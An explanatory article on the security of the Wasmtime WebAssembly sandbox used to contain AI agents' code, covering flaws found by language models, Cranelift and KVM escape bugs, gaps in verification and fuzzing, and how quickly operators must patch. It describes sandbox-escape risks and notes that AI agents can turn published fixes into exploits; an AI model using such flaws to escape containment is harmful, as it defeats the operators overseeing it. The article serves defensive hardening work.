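People are looking harder for flaws, and with better tools. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Other projects have seen similar surges. Typanski's *90 Days Later* (2026) reports that the developers of Zeek, a network monitor, gained access to an OpenAI model for security research in April and published 74 advisories within a few months.

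Wasmtime's April search also seemed to run out of flaws to find. The agents found less after the first week and no new security flaws after the second. If the code had been nearly free of flaws by then, later searches of the same compilers should have found little.

The two October compiler flaws were worse than the April flaws. They affected hosts with default settings, which the April flaws did not, and one affected Cranelift on x86-64, the combination that Bytecode Alliance describes as the most used in production and the most closely examined. Both also affect the 24.x versions, which date from 2024, so they were already in the code in April. The diminishing returns in April therefore reflected the limits of one set of tools and prompts more than the number of flaws left in the code.

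Developers are removing old flaws, but they are also adding features that bring new ones. Of the 42 flaws from October and November, 23 first appeared in version 46.0.0 or later, so they were at most about five months old. Many concern WASI 0.3 and asynchronous calls.

The long-term support version 36 avoided 26 of the 42 flaws because it lacks the newer code. But until 36.0.19 it contained the October flaw that affected all processors, even though the regular releases had been free of that flaw since 43.0.0 in the spring.

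Both explanations are partly right. Intensive searching accounts for much of the increase, and each fix makes the sandbox stronger. But the sandbox was weaker than its users believed. According to OffSeq's list, every version before the December fixes had at least one critical flaw. An operator who runs hostile code should assume that the current version also has a critical flaw.

### Kernels and hypervisors

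Counts of flaws can't show whether Wasmtime is weaker than a kernel or a microVM. The Linux kernel's developers assign an identifier to almost any fix that might affect security, so the kernel's total is far higher. Many of those fixes are for drivers and features that a sandbox never uses.

In October, Vercel, a cloud company that runs AI agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, confirmed a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. A security researcher found the flaw through Vercel's bug bounty programme, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw let a microVM read the host's memory in Vercel's live service. The researcher ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

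So the stronger boundary failed in the same month as Wasmtime's. This weakens the argument that agents are safe once each has its own kernel, but it doesn't make the two boundaries equal. An attacker who has to get through both needs an exploitable flaw in each at the same time.

### What verification and fuzzing missed

Before April, researchers had mathematically verified some of the rules that the Cranelift compiler uses to turn each operation in a program into processor instructions. For each verified rule, the proof shows that the instructions produce the same result as the original operation for every possible input, which testing cannot do.

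The critical Cranelift flaw in April was nevertheless in one of these rules. A change in version 32.0.0 had introduced it, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. When the developers updated the model, the verification immediately found the flaw the language models had found. The developers now plan to run the verification on every change to the rules.

This would close the gap that let the April flaw through. It probably wouldn't have caught the October flaws, which seem to concern how Cranelift tracks values and places branches, not whether individual rules are correct.

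Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, covers more of Wasmtime but had gaps as well:

- The tests for passing text between components generated only valid text. All three flaws in this part of the code involved mistakes in handling invalid text, and Bytecode Alliance believes that fuzzing with invalid text could have found them.
- Neither compiler had continuous fuzzing on ARM64, because Google's OSS-Fuzz, the free service that Wasmtime uses, doesn't run on those processors. The developers don't know whether it would have found the ARM64 flaws.

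The developers want to fill both gaps, though testing that invalid programs fail correctly has proved harder than testing that valid ones work. They also intend to use language models to search for flaws before giving any new feature their highest level of support.

### How quickly operators have to update

Wasmtime's developers prepare security fixes in private and announce the release date in advance. Crichton (2026) gave three days' notice of a critical fix in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*, without describing the flaw. Operators could then arrange for someone to install it on the day of release.

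Speed matters more now that attackers have the same tools. In an open-source project, the fix itself is a public clue to the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into a working attack, which leaves less time between disclosure and exploitation.

Keeping Wasmtime patched takes a lot of work. Version 36 received 18 updates in 283 days, from 36.0.6 in February to 36.0.24 in December, or about one every 16 days. ARM64 hosts that installed the April fixes still had the second October flaw. Long-term support versions are supported for two years, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime LTS Releases*, and other versions for two months. Support for the 24.x series ended in August 2026, so operators who still used it in October received no fix for either compiler flaw.

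Debian's stable release still lacks the February fix, and Debian lists it as vulnerable to both critical flaws from April and both compiler flaws from October. A developer who installs a sandbox as a Python package also depends on the package's author to allow a fixed version of Wasmtime.

Between updates, embedders can reduce the risk by keeping the Spectre protections and the inaccessible regions around linear memory, and by switching off features their guests don't need. They should also discard a store after a timeout or a trap, because stack.watch lists a flaw that could corrupt memory if an application kept using such a store.

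The host process should have as few powers as possible. If it runs under its own user account, can open only one agent's files and belongs to a cgroup, an escaped guest gains little beyond what that agent already had, unless it also exploits a kernel flaw. A microVM adds another boundary, but the operator has to keep it up to date too. In October, the KVM flaw and the two Cranelift flaws became public 16 days apart.
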